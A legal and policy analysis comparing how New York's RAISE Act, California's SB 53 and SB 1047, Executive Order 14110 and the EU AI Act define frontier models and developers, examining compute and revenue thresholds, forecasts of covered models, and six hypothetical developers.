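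The amended definition therefore keeps up better as compute gets cheaper, but it is worse at identifying well-funded companies without customers. It also misses small models with frontier abilities. The June text covered these at least when a large developer had distilled them from its own frontier model and spent enough on the distillation.

The missing rule on buyers creates another gap. If a laboratory trained a frontier model and sold it outright to a large retailer, the retailer wouldn't be a frontier developer on the plain wording, even if it had billions in revenue, because it didn't train the model. The June text would have made the retailer responsible if the laboratory kept no rights.

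### The link to New York, the start date and registration

The Act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Both versions have this condition, which legislators added in the 3 June text. The words "in part" make it easy to meet. A company that trains a model in Texas and offers it to customers in New York deploys it partly in New York. A model with no customers in New York could still be covered if engineers in a Manhattan office helped develop it.

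A company could try to avoid the law by blocking New York customers and keeping its staff elsewhere, but the size of the New York market makes this unattractive, and a company based in California would still have to comply with SB 53. Cooley notes that SB 53 has no similar clause but that California courts generally presume state laws don't apply beyond the state's borders, so the two laws may differ less in geographic reach than their wording suggests.

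The exemption for universities now has a geographical limit. A university in Boston that trained a frontier model and let researchers in New York use it wouldn't be exempt, though one in Manhattan would be. As with the old exemption, hardly any university is likely to need this one while the compute threshold stays at 10^26 operations. The amended Act also exempts Empire AI, the state's public-private research computing consortium.

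The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a company's 2026 revenue will determine whether it has the full duties when the law starts.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It must also pay a share of the office's costs. SB 53 requires neither. The amended Act sets no separate date for the first filing and gives no grace period, so a company already operating in New York needs a statement in place on 1 January 2027. Developers must renew their statements at least every two years.

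The statement lists the company's name, New York offices, contacts and main owners. For a privately held company, the owners listed include everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. That could help the office check whether a start-up has an affiliate whose revenue should count, although a 5 percent shareholder won't usually control the company.

The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will include only those above the revenue threshold. The EU's list names models instead of companies. Smaller frontier developers don't have to register, so the office may not learn of one until it publishes a transparency report or has a critical incident. Extending the registration duty to these developers, without the fee, would have been a simple way to find out how many there are.

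A company that fails to register can be fined $1,000 a day and charged the fees it owes. The penalty clause mistakenly refers to a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. It presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

The office can also write rules to implement the Act. It doesn't seem able to change the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds through these rules, and can only recommend amendments to them in its annual reports from January 2028. But it could probably explain how to apply them, for example by specifying whether the compute total for reinforcement learning includes a model's attempts at each task. Cooley says the agency administering SB 53 has no similar rule-making power. New York's office could therefore interpret a definition that California wrote, and companies covered in both states would have good reason to count compute the same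 way in both.

### Illinois, Congress and preemption

In his State of the State address on 8 January 2026, Governor Newsom called SB 53 "a template for the nation". Illinois adopted the $500 million revenue test in SB 315, signed in July 2026. The House draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act had used the same figure in June.

A shared revenue figure makes it easier for a company to predict where it will have duties, but it also means that a company that wrongly escapes the heaviest duties in one state escapes them in the others. If New York had kept its spending test, a laboratory with large investments and no revenue would have escaped those duties in California but not in New York.

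A valid federal law that preempted, or overrode, the state laws could remove the remaining differences. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with it. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the RAISE Act could face such a challenge. The order didn't repeal any state definition, and Cooley's spring 2026 comparison advised companies that both states' laws remained valid until Congress or the courts acted.

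Davis Wright Tremaine expected federal lawyers to rely on several constitutional arguments. One was that publication duties force companies to speak. If a court agreed, it could strike down those duties without changing which companies the Act covers. Another was that a state may not, in effect, regulate business across the whole country. This argument could affect the Act's scope, because the Act applies even to models only partly deployed in New York. A court that accepted it might require a closer connection to the state but leave the compute and revenue tests unchanged.

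An Act of Congress could go further and bar states from regulating frontier AI safety at all. The federal definition would then replace the state ones in deciding who had safety duties. If it used the same revenue test and a similar compute test, the list of large companies covered might hardly change. But California and New York also place lighter duties on frontier developers with revenue below $500 million. If the federal law covered only large developers, the smaller ones would have neither state nor federal duties on frontier safety.

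A narrower preemption clause could block state rules only for the companies that the federal law covered. States could still regulate laboratories with little revenue, or models distilled for a few million dollars. New York could restore its June 2025 tests for companies the federal law didn't cover. Under broader preemption, it would have to persuade Congress to adopt them.

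## How well training compute identifies the most capable models

New York and California now share a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so if that threshold covers the wrong models, it does so in both states. In mid-2024, when hardly anyone had trained a model with that much compute, researchers were already debating how well training compute identifies capable models. At least one company has since trained one that large, and there is now some evidence to test the researchers' arguments.

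### Two positions from 2024

Heim and Koessler defended compute as a first filter, partly because it can be known in advance and tracks a developer's budget. They also argued that it is hard to evade. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark without losing much else, but cutting training compute without improving its methods produces a weaker model. Regulators in other fields also use crude screens that don't measure harm but help them decide where to look. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and the EU's Digital Services Act singles out platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

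*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued against relying on training compute to identify the most capable models. Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, at the time, and Cohere repeated her argument for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. She pointed to a public leaderboard of open models, where the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. She attributed such gains to cleaner data, instruction tuning, distillation and other techniques that add little or no training compute.

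Hooker also questioned whether anyone could justify a particular compute threshold. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that relate compute to a model's error in predicting text. They predict specific abilities, such as planning a cyberattack, much less reliably. No government had explained why danger should begin at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

Her point about the missing justification still holds, but the leaderboard is weaker evidence than it seems because it sorts models by parameter count rather than training compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A 176-billion-parameter model, the size of another model that was outperformed in her comparisons, uses the same amount after only about 680 billion tokens. Some of the large models may therefore have had no more training compute than the small ones that beat them.

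The small models were also mostly overtaking older large ones. Heim and Koessler accepted that this would happen and regarded it as gradual progress rather than evasion. It matters little for a law aimed at the most advanced models of the day, but a great deal for one aimed at a fixed level of danger.

The two sides disagree less about specialised models. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 operations for biology, and Hooker noted that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had used six times that amount without appearing decidedly riskier than earlier ones. Heim and Koessler were unsure that compute thresholds made sense for biological tools, since data quality matters more for them and they need about a hundredth of the compute. These doubts support part of Governor Newsom's reason for vetoing SB 1047, but they don't provide a better way to identify small, dangerous models.

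### Which models are above the thresholds

Most leading developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI searched new releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads for large models. When possible, it calculated compute from details of the model or its hardware. For many closed language models, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, using models with known compute as a guide.

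By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models with estimated training compute at or above 10^25 FLOP, but it graded only nine of those estimates as high-precision. It could not confidently place another 22 models below the threshold. Three of the 33 listed models generate video, and Epoch AI found no biology models that reached the threshold.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's grade |
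|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | High precision |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |

Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models whose compute was known. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen2.5 72B, a Chinese model, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. The European Commission expects a provider's own estimate to be within 30 percent, so a regulator relying on public information would have a much less accurate estimate than the provider.

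Estimates made this way also can't settle the argument between Hooker and her critics. If a researcher infers a model's compute from its scores, the two will appear correlated.

xAI's Grok 3 is the clearest case above 10^26, because its estimate comes from hardware, training time and company statements. Grok 4 probably used slightly more compute. Epoch AI estimated that its training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, based partly on an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up from Grok 3. If the hours are roughly right, the total would be below 10^26 only if the chips ran at under 12 percent of their 16-bit peak. In July 2026, an Epoch AI summary page gave a figure of about 5 × 10^26 and still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

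Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is therefore wrong to say that no current model meets SB 53's threshold and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. Even without Grok, Llama 3.1 405B is within a factor of three of the threshold, according to Meta's published figures. The article also says that five to eight companies currently fall under the law, but the law covers only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) said on 17 September 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, that some recent models were thought to have crossed 10^26.

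Much less is known about 2026. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked GPT-6 Astra first on its index of capabilities, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but no research group seems to have published an estimate of the training compute for any of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use in total, but those totals don't show how much went into any one training run. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a leading run a year after Grok 4 would use about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. Grok 4 still has the highest published estimate, probably more because of secrecy than because growth has stopped.

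Outsiders can't always verify how much compute a company used to train a model. The public mostly can't, and companies that own their data centres have no cloud provider to check them.

### How many models will be above them by 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of models above each threshold. It first projects the world's total AI compute. Extrapolating from past growth in training compute gives 6.3-fold growth a year, while a detailed forecast of chip supply and use gives 3.4-fold. The paper gives the second figure three times as much weight, for an average of about 4.1-fold.

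Next, they assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically used about 90 percent of the compute for training released models. A program then drew models at random from each size band until the compute ran out. They ran it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, including the largest run's share of a year's training compute, which they put between 5 and 50 percent.

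The table gives their median forecast for all models released by the end of each year, with the range that contains 90 percent of the results.

| Threshold (FLOP) | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the forecast range. This is a fairly weak test because they had derived the trends from data for the same years. Their figure of 23 models for 2024 is also very close to the 24 in Epoch AI's data, but they had taken the size of that year's largest training run from that data.

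Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead started its forecast from investment in the largest training run. It forecast about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its scenarios for 2030 ranged from 61 to 528 models. The two teams' central forecasts for the start of 2027 are close, but both teams used the same database, so neither forecast accounts for models missing from it.

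Neither forecast estimates how many companies a law would cover. One developer may have several models, and some Chinese models never reach the EU or US market. Kumar and Manning also leave out companies that modify other developers' models, and including them could raise the number of companies covered. Still, the number of covered models grows in both forecasts. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months, so a regulator set up to oversee a handful of models will soon have many more to oversee.

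### What better algorithms do to a fixed number

While more models pass a fixed threshold, the compute needed for any given ability falls. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 takes this much after *t* years:

C = 10^26 ÷ r^t

There is no settled value for *r*. In 2024, Heim and Koessler found only a few papers on the subject, and researchers disagreed about which measure of performance to use and when in a model's development to apply it. The table therefore shows three assumed rates. The slowest is the one used earlier to illustrate SB 1047's April wording.

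| Year | Halves every two years | Falls threefold a year | Falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2025 | 7.1 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2026 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 2027 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

At the threefold rate, the compute needed to train a model with this ability falls below the EU's threshold after about two years and one month. This takes 15 months at the sixfold rate and more than six and a half years at the slowest rate. Whether the EU's threshold would still cover such a model in 2026 therefore depends on the rate used.

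The cost falls even faster because compute also gets cheaper. Based on the prices and trend Heim and Koessler used, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $4 million in 2026 at the threefold rate and $1 million at the sixfold rate. Many start-ups could afford that.

Efficiency also varies between developers at any one time. In Epoch AI's accuracy test, DeepSeek-V2's benchmark scores implied training compute of 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but DeepSeek had used only 1.0 × 10^24. Some of this gap is error in the method, but if most of it reflects more efficient training, DeepSeek was well over a year ahead of the reference models, assuming efficiency triples each year.

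Small models seem to trail the most capable models by only a short time. In a review of its 2025 research, Epoch AI concluded that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available in less than a year in open models that run on a personal computer. Such models have to be fairly small. One with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so most of them are probably below every general threshold in the five instruments.

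Compute still matters because leading developers use the better algorithms too, so a larger training run can still produce the best model of its year. Small models also catch up partly by learning from the outputs of large ones. Better algorithms weaken the link between a fixed amount of compute and a fixed level of ability, but they don't necessarily change which models are the most capable.

### Compute spent after pre-training and while answering

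For several years, the largest training runs tended to produce the best language models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece that treats GPT-4 as a current model, said frontier models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute". OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-known exception. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each earlier GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the pattern.

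Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only months earlier. It attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training. GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment in some respects. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

If GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, as Epoch AI's mid-2025 list estimated, and GPT-5 took less, then OpenAI's new flagship fell short of SB 53's definition of a frontier model, which requires more than 10^26. The estimate is imprecise, and an error of the usual size could put GPT-4.5 at 1.4 × 10^26, so GPT-5 may have been on either side of the threshold. But a definition meant for frontier models shouldn't leave it unclear whether one of the most prominent models in the world is covered.

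SB 53 and the EU rules both count a developer's own post-training, so they would include the extra post-training that went into GPT-5. OpenAI got more capability out of each operation. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A test based on a company's total research compute would therefore probably have shown an increase, even though the count for the final model fell.

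GPT-5 may be a temporary exception. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5 once the company had worked out how to scale post-training. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra without publishing a compute figure, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the forecast was right.

A separate problem is that a model's compute total under all five instruments excludes the compute it uses to answer. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or make many attempts and pick the best. For a model with 405 billion parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. If the model writes a million tokens of reasoning and failed attempts first, the answer takes about a thousand times as much. The answer may be considerably better, but the model's training compute is unchanged.

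*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference compute threatens the whole approach of using training-compute thresholds, because users could run a model below the threshold with enough extra compute to match those above it. The paper acknowledges that performance tends to level off, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it. But researchers can raise that limit with further work, and the paper reproduces a chart from the ARC Prize, a reasoning benchmark, on which performance had not leveled off after a 10,000-fold increase.

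Heim and Koessler expected enhancements after pre-training to improve models, but not by several generations. They suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower than otherwise to allow for future improvements. A regulator worried about models trained with 10^26 operations would therefore set its threshold at 10^25. This buffer covers only part of the 5-fold to 20-fold range of gains they cited, and it will be less adequate if gains from longer reasoning keep growing.

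High running costs offer some protection, since a company can't spend $1,000 on every customer's question. But someone designing a weapon may need only a few very good answers, so a model below the threshold could be unremarkable in everyday use yet dangerous when used by someone with a large budget.

### What the proposed remedies would need

Raising the threshold is the simplest remedy, and some European governments want it. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about 23 models exceeded 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 will exceed 10^26 at the end of 2026, and 27 will exceed 10^27 at the end of 2028. Legislators would have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years to keep the regulator's workload roughly constant.

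Legislatures would have to lower the threshold ninefold over the same two years to keep covering a constant level of ability at the threefold rate. The two thresholds would then be 90 times apart, having started from the same number. No schedule of updates can achieve both aims, so a legislature that raises its threshold needs another way to cover dangerous models below it. The EU can designate such models, but California and New York have no similar mechanism.

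A relative threshold would adjust automatically. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that, in each three-month period, covers any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model at the period's start. Their median forecasts are 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, much steadier than the count under a fixed threshold, though the 90 percent ranges extend from 6 to 35.

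To set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, the regulator has to know the size of that run, which developers currently keep secret. Developers would have to report it in confidence, and the regulator would have to publish the threshold early enough for others to plan around it. One company could also move the threshold for everyone. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 operations. If xAI then used 5 × 10^27 operations for its next model, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and exempt new models the size of Grok 3, even though they would be no safer than before.

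Hooker would rank models on an index of several measures, including specialised tests for the risks that governments care about, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent each year. This avoids relying on compute alone and guarantees the regulator some models to inspect. But the number examined would depend on which models are counted. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, of which it considered 156 notable. The top tenth would be about 32 models if all of them counted and about 16 if only the notable ones did, and developers could enlarge it by releasing more small models. A company might also have to wait for the year's ranking to learn whether its model was covered, which would be too late for duties that apply during training.

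Regulators could instead adjust compute for better algorithms. "Effective compute" is the amount of compute a model's performance would have required with older methods. At the threefold rate, 10^26 operations in 2026 are equivalent to 9 × 10^26 with 2024 methods. Heim and Koessler find the idea promising but advise against using it in regulation yet, because it requires an agreed reference model, an agreed measure of performance, and details of training methods that companies guard closely.

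To work as a legal threshold, capability tests would need access to the model, safeguards against deliberate underperformance, fixed questions and pass marks, and a rule for how much compute the model may use while answering. Without that rule, a developer that tests its model with short answers could truthfully report that it lacks an ability that appears when the model reasons for an hour. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* makes the related point that if a compute threshold also counted the compute used to run the model, it would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself.

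Compute is still hard to replace as a first filter for deciding which models companies must report and test before any heavier duties apply. At the sixfold rate, the threshold would need to be below 2.8 × 10^24 operations in 2026 to include models with the abilities that required 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a low threshold would also cover many harmless models and small companies, so the reports would have to be short and the first tests cheap, preferably run by the regulator.

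It would also bring in companies that regulators have never heard of, some of which might not report. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* suggests monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers to help find undeclared training runs. Monitoring works best for very large runs. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips, which could perform 2.8 × 10^24 operations in about 82 days at 40 percent of peak speed, is much easier to overlook than the one that trained Grok 4.

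## The same six developers under each definition

Changing one threshold can affect some companies but not others. Applying every definition to the same companies shows which parts of the wording matter. The table compares the five instruments, including both versions of New York's Act.

| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk class | SB 1047, final bill | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended 2026 |
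|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | High-impact capabilities, with a presumption above 10^25 FLOP; or designation | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Foundation model above 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Same as SB 53, with a link to New York |
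| Company test | None | None | None | More than $500 million in revenue, for the main duties | More than $100 million spent in total on training frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
| How the tests join | "Or" | "Or" | "And" | "And" for the main duties; compute alone for the lighter ones | "And", with distillation as an alternative model test | Same as SB 53 |
| Fine-tuning | No rule | Modifier becomes the provider above a third of the original compute | New covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost more than $10 million | Adds to the model's total, but a frontier developer must itself use more than 10^26 | No rule | Same as SB 53 |
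| Distillation | No rule | Parent's training doesn't count; private synthetic data does | No rule | No separate rule | Covered above $5 million | No separate rule |
| Who may change the numbers | Secretary of Commerce | Commission, by delegated act | State agency for compute, with a board's approval; legislature for dollars | Legislature, with yearly advice | Legislature | Legislature, with yearly advice |
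| Status, October 2026 | Revoked January 2025 | In force; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Replaced March 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 |

The least certain entry is who may change New York's thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state's Department of Financial Services as having broad rulemaking authority. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* contrasts that authority with California's advisory reviews. But the rulemaking clause in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers implementing rules and extra reporting or publication requirements, and does not mention new thresholds.

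### Assumptions and results

All six developers are invented. They sell general-purpose language models in the EU, California and New York. None has affiliates or earlier frontier models unless stated. Dollar figures are average market prices for cloud compute. Every instrument applies with its original numbers, as if nobody had revoked, vetoed or replaced it.

In the results below, "full" and "light" are the two tiers of duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. A question mark means the answer depends on an unsettled reading.

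| Developer | Order 14110 | EU | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE 2025 | RAISE 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Giant: $20 billion revenue; 3 × 10^26 operations for $300 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full | Yes | Full |
| 2. Start-up: $50 million revenue; 2 × 10^26 for $200 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Light | Yes | Light |
| 3. Mid-scale developer: $2 billion revenue; 4 × 10^25 | No | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption | No | No | No | No |
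| 4a. Model the giant distils from its own: 5 × 10^24 for $8 million | No | ? | No | No | Yes (?) | No |
| 4b. The same model from an independent distiller | No | No (?) | No | No | No | No |
| 5. Fine-tuner: adds 4 × 10^25 for $15 million to an open model of 2 × 10^26 | ? | No if it knows the original compute; otherwise yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 6. Low-cost trainer: 1.2 × 10^26 for $80 million | Yes | Yes | No (?) | Full or light, by revenue | No (?) | Full or light, by revenue |

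### 1. The giant

All six definitions cover the giant, but they differ on when its duties start. Suppose it settles its plan on 1 March, trains from 1 May to 1 August, and releases the model on 1 November.

The EU's notice is due by 15 March. Executive Order 14110 also covered planned training, and the giant would have reported by 15 April under the rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. SB 1047 required a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before training began on 1 May. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the giant becomes a frontier developer on that day. The June 2025 RAISE text didn't apply until the giant had trained the model, in August, and its safety protocol was due before deployment.

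The earliest and latest dates are about five months apart because the definitions use different verbs. A law can apply to a company that knows it will cross a threshold, has begun to train, or has trained. The difference mostly disappears for a company that already has a frontier model, because it would already be a large developer when it planned its next training run.

### 2. The start-up

The start-up has spent four times its annual revenue on one training run. Four of the six definitions treat it like the giant, because they don't depend on revenue. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act put it in the lower tier, where it must publish a short transparency report and report critical incidents but doesn't have to write a safety plan.

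Gluck wrote in an earlier edition of her comparison, which covered the June text, that neither state's law was scoped to apply to small developers. That is true of New York's June text only if "small" means low spending. The start-up is small by sales, but the text would have given it the same duties as the giant and exposed it to a penalty of up to $10 million, a fifth of its revenue, for a first violation. The main penalty clause in the amended Act applies only to large frontier developers, as in California.

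The EU has no lower tier, and its maximum fine can be a larger share of revenue for the start-up than for the giant. The giant's maximum is 3 percent of its turnover, or $600 million, while the start-up's is the fixed €15 million, roughly a third of its annual revenue. The European Commission promised particular consideration in enforcement for companies placing their first systemic-risk model on the market after August 2025, but the start-up is still covered by the rules.

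The revenue test separates the start-up from the giant in the two state laws. But if a company with $600 million in revenue took control of the start-up, the two would be affiliates and the start-up would probably move into the upper tier. The timing isn't entirely clear, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, when the companies were not yet affiliated.

New York's office might also narrow the gap between the tiers without changing the $500 million figure. Its power to add reporting or publication requirements isn't expressly limited to large frontier developers, so it could arguably require more from the start-up than the short report.

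If the start-up keeps its model in-house, it would still have needed a safety protocol under New York's June text, but SB 53 wouldn't require it to publish even the transparency report. The European Commission's position is in between. It considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A start-up that uses its model to write the software it sells could therefore be covered, but one that only experiments with its model probably wouldn't be.

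### 3. The mid-scale developer

The mid-scale developer's $2 billion in revenue is four times the threshold in SB 53, but the law's revenue test applies only to companies above 10^26 operations, and this one used 4 × 10^25. At the prices used earlier for SB 1047, its training run costs about $51 million, which is also too little to meet the cost tests in SB 1047 and New York's June text.

In the EU, the company's model is estimated at four times the compute threshold. Even if the estimate is 30 percent too high, the true figure is 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company can't plausibly avoid notifying the Commission. It can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, which has some merit in 2026 because Grok 4 probably took more than ten times as much compute. The outcome then depends on benchmark scores, and the company has to comply while it waits for the Commission's decision.

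The tenfold difference between the EU and American thresholds accounts for all of this. A capability clause could have had a similar effect without a lower compute threshold. SB 1047's April 2024 wording set the bar at the performance that 10^26 operations could achieve that year. It would have covered the mid-scale developer in 2025 if training became three times as efficient each year, but not if the compute needed for the same performance halved only every two years. The developer would have had trouble knowing whether the clause applied to it.

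### 4. The distilled model

Suppose the small model's developer trains it from scratch on answers from the giant's model, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model's own training takes 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of the American one. Executive Order 14110, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act therefore do not cover it, whoever made it.

SB 1047 left it out too. The bill extended some duties to "derivatives" of a covered model, but the derivatives that Foley & Lardner (2024) and Inside Global Tech list are copies and fine-tuned versions. A model with newly trained parameters is neither, even if it answers most questions the same way as the covered model.

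Of the six, only New York's June text has a clause written for this situation. The parent qualifies and $8 million exceeds the $5 million threshold, so the small model is a frontier model if its capabilities are "similar or equivalent" to the parent's. The giant could have disputed that they were.

If the giant made the model, the June text's safety duties would have covered it, because the giant had already spent over $100 million. An independent distiller would have had no duties until its thirteenth such model brought its total spending to $104 million. The clause gave both companies' models the same legal status, but the company test exempted the distiller.

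The EU's result also depends on who made the model. The European Commission's broad definition of a model conflicts with its counting rule on distillation, so the giant's small model may be in the systemic-risk class because its parent model is, or it may be counted separately, with its own total of 5 × 10^24.

**An independent distiller** doesn't have this problem, but it has to consider the operations used to generate its training data. A parent with 405 billion parameters uses about 8.1 × 10^11 operations to generate each token. Generating about 6.2 trillion privately held tokens would add 5 × 10^24 operations and bring the total to the EU's threshold. A company that buys the parent's output through an online service may not know the parent's size, and so can't calculate this figure reliably. The rules also don't specify whether it must count operations that another company performed for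 it.

Which of the six developers a law covers depends on whether it has a distillation rule, whether it also sets criteria for the company, and how broadly it defines a model. Moving the American compute threshold to 10^25 would not change which of them are covered.

### 5. The fine-tuner

Suppose the start-up publishes its model's parameters. An unrelated company downloads them and trains the model further, using 4 × 10^25 operations. It pays only $15 million because compute has become cheaper since the original run. Training the modified model took 2.4 × 10^26 operations in total, of which the second company performed a sixth.

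Under SB 53, the model is probably a frontier model, since its total includes the original training. But a frontier developer, as defined in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. The fine-tuner's 4 × 10^25 operations fall short, so it has no duties as a frontier developer, even if it earns $10 billion a year. To become one, it would need to use more than 6 × 10^25 further operations on the model. If it planned to do so from the beginning, it would qualify on its first day of training. The amended RAISE Act copies the wording of this definition.

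The EU's answer depends on what the fine-tuner knows:

- **It knows the original took 2 × 10^26 operations.** A third of that is about 6.7 × 10^25. The fine-tuner used 4 × 10^25, or 20 percent, so it normally doesn't become the provider.
- **It doesn't know and can't estimate the figure.** The threshold is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, because the original is in the systemic-risk class. The fine-tuner is twelve times over it and takes on the full duties.

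The fine-tuner can avoid the much lower threshold by estimating the original model's training compute. It can count an open model's parameters, but may have to guess how many tokens the start-up used. The fine-tuner becomes the provider if the original compute was below 1.2 × 10^26 operations, three times what the fine-tuner used. If the true figure is 30 percent below an estimate of 2 × 10^26, it is 1.4 × 10^26, and the fine-tuner is still exempt under the one-third rule.

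That rule is only indicative, and the start-up's own decisions can override the result. Suppose the start-up releases the model outside the EU and clearly rules out use there. If another company then built the model into a system and sold that system in the EU, the European Commission would consider that company the model's provider, regardless of how little the company had fine-tuned the model.

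SB 1047 produces the opposite result from SB 53. The fine-tuner exceeds both the compute and the cost thresholds for a new covered model in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, and owes a developer's duties. The bill's text includes models above these thresholds in its definition of a covered model, although Inside Global Tech described them as derivatives, which would have left more responsibility with the start-up. The original must also be a covered model, and the start-up's model qualifies because its training run cost $200 million. If the original had come from the low-cost trainer, whose run cost $80 million, neither it nor the fine-tuned version would be covered.

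It is unclear whether New York's June text covers the fine-tuned model, because the cost of the "final training run" could mean the start-up's $200 million or the fine-tuner's $15 million. Under either reading, the fine-tuner isn't a large developer, because it has spent only $15 million itself and downloading a copy didn't give it the start-up's full intellectual property rights.

Executive Order 14110 leaves the most doubt about the modified model. Its threshold applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that wording covers the modified model. The 2024 proposal applied to training runs instead, so a run of 4 × 10^25 operations would probably not have required a notice.

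These results differ because the definitions treat the original developer's compute differently. SB 53 does not count it when identifying the developer, the EU compares the modifier's compute against it, and SB 1047 requires only that the original model be covered.

### 6. The low-cost trainer

This developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is twelve times the EU's threshold and enough that it had to report under Executive Order 14110. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also cover it, with full duties if its revenue is $1 billion and light duties if its revenue is $40 million. SB 1047 and New York's June text exempt it if the training run's cost, as each text calculates it, is $80 million.

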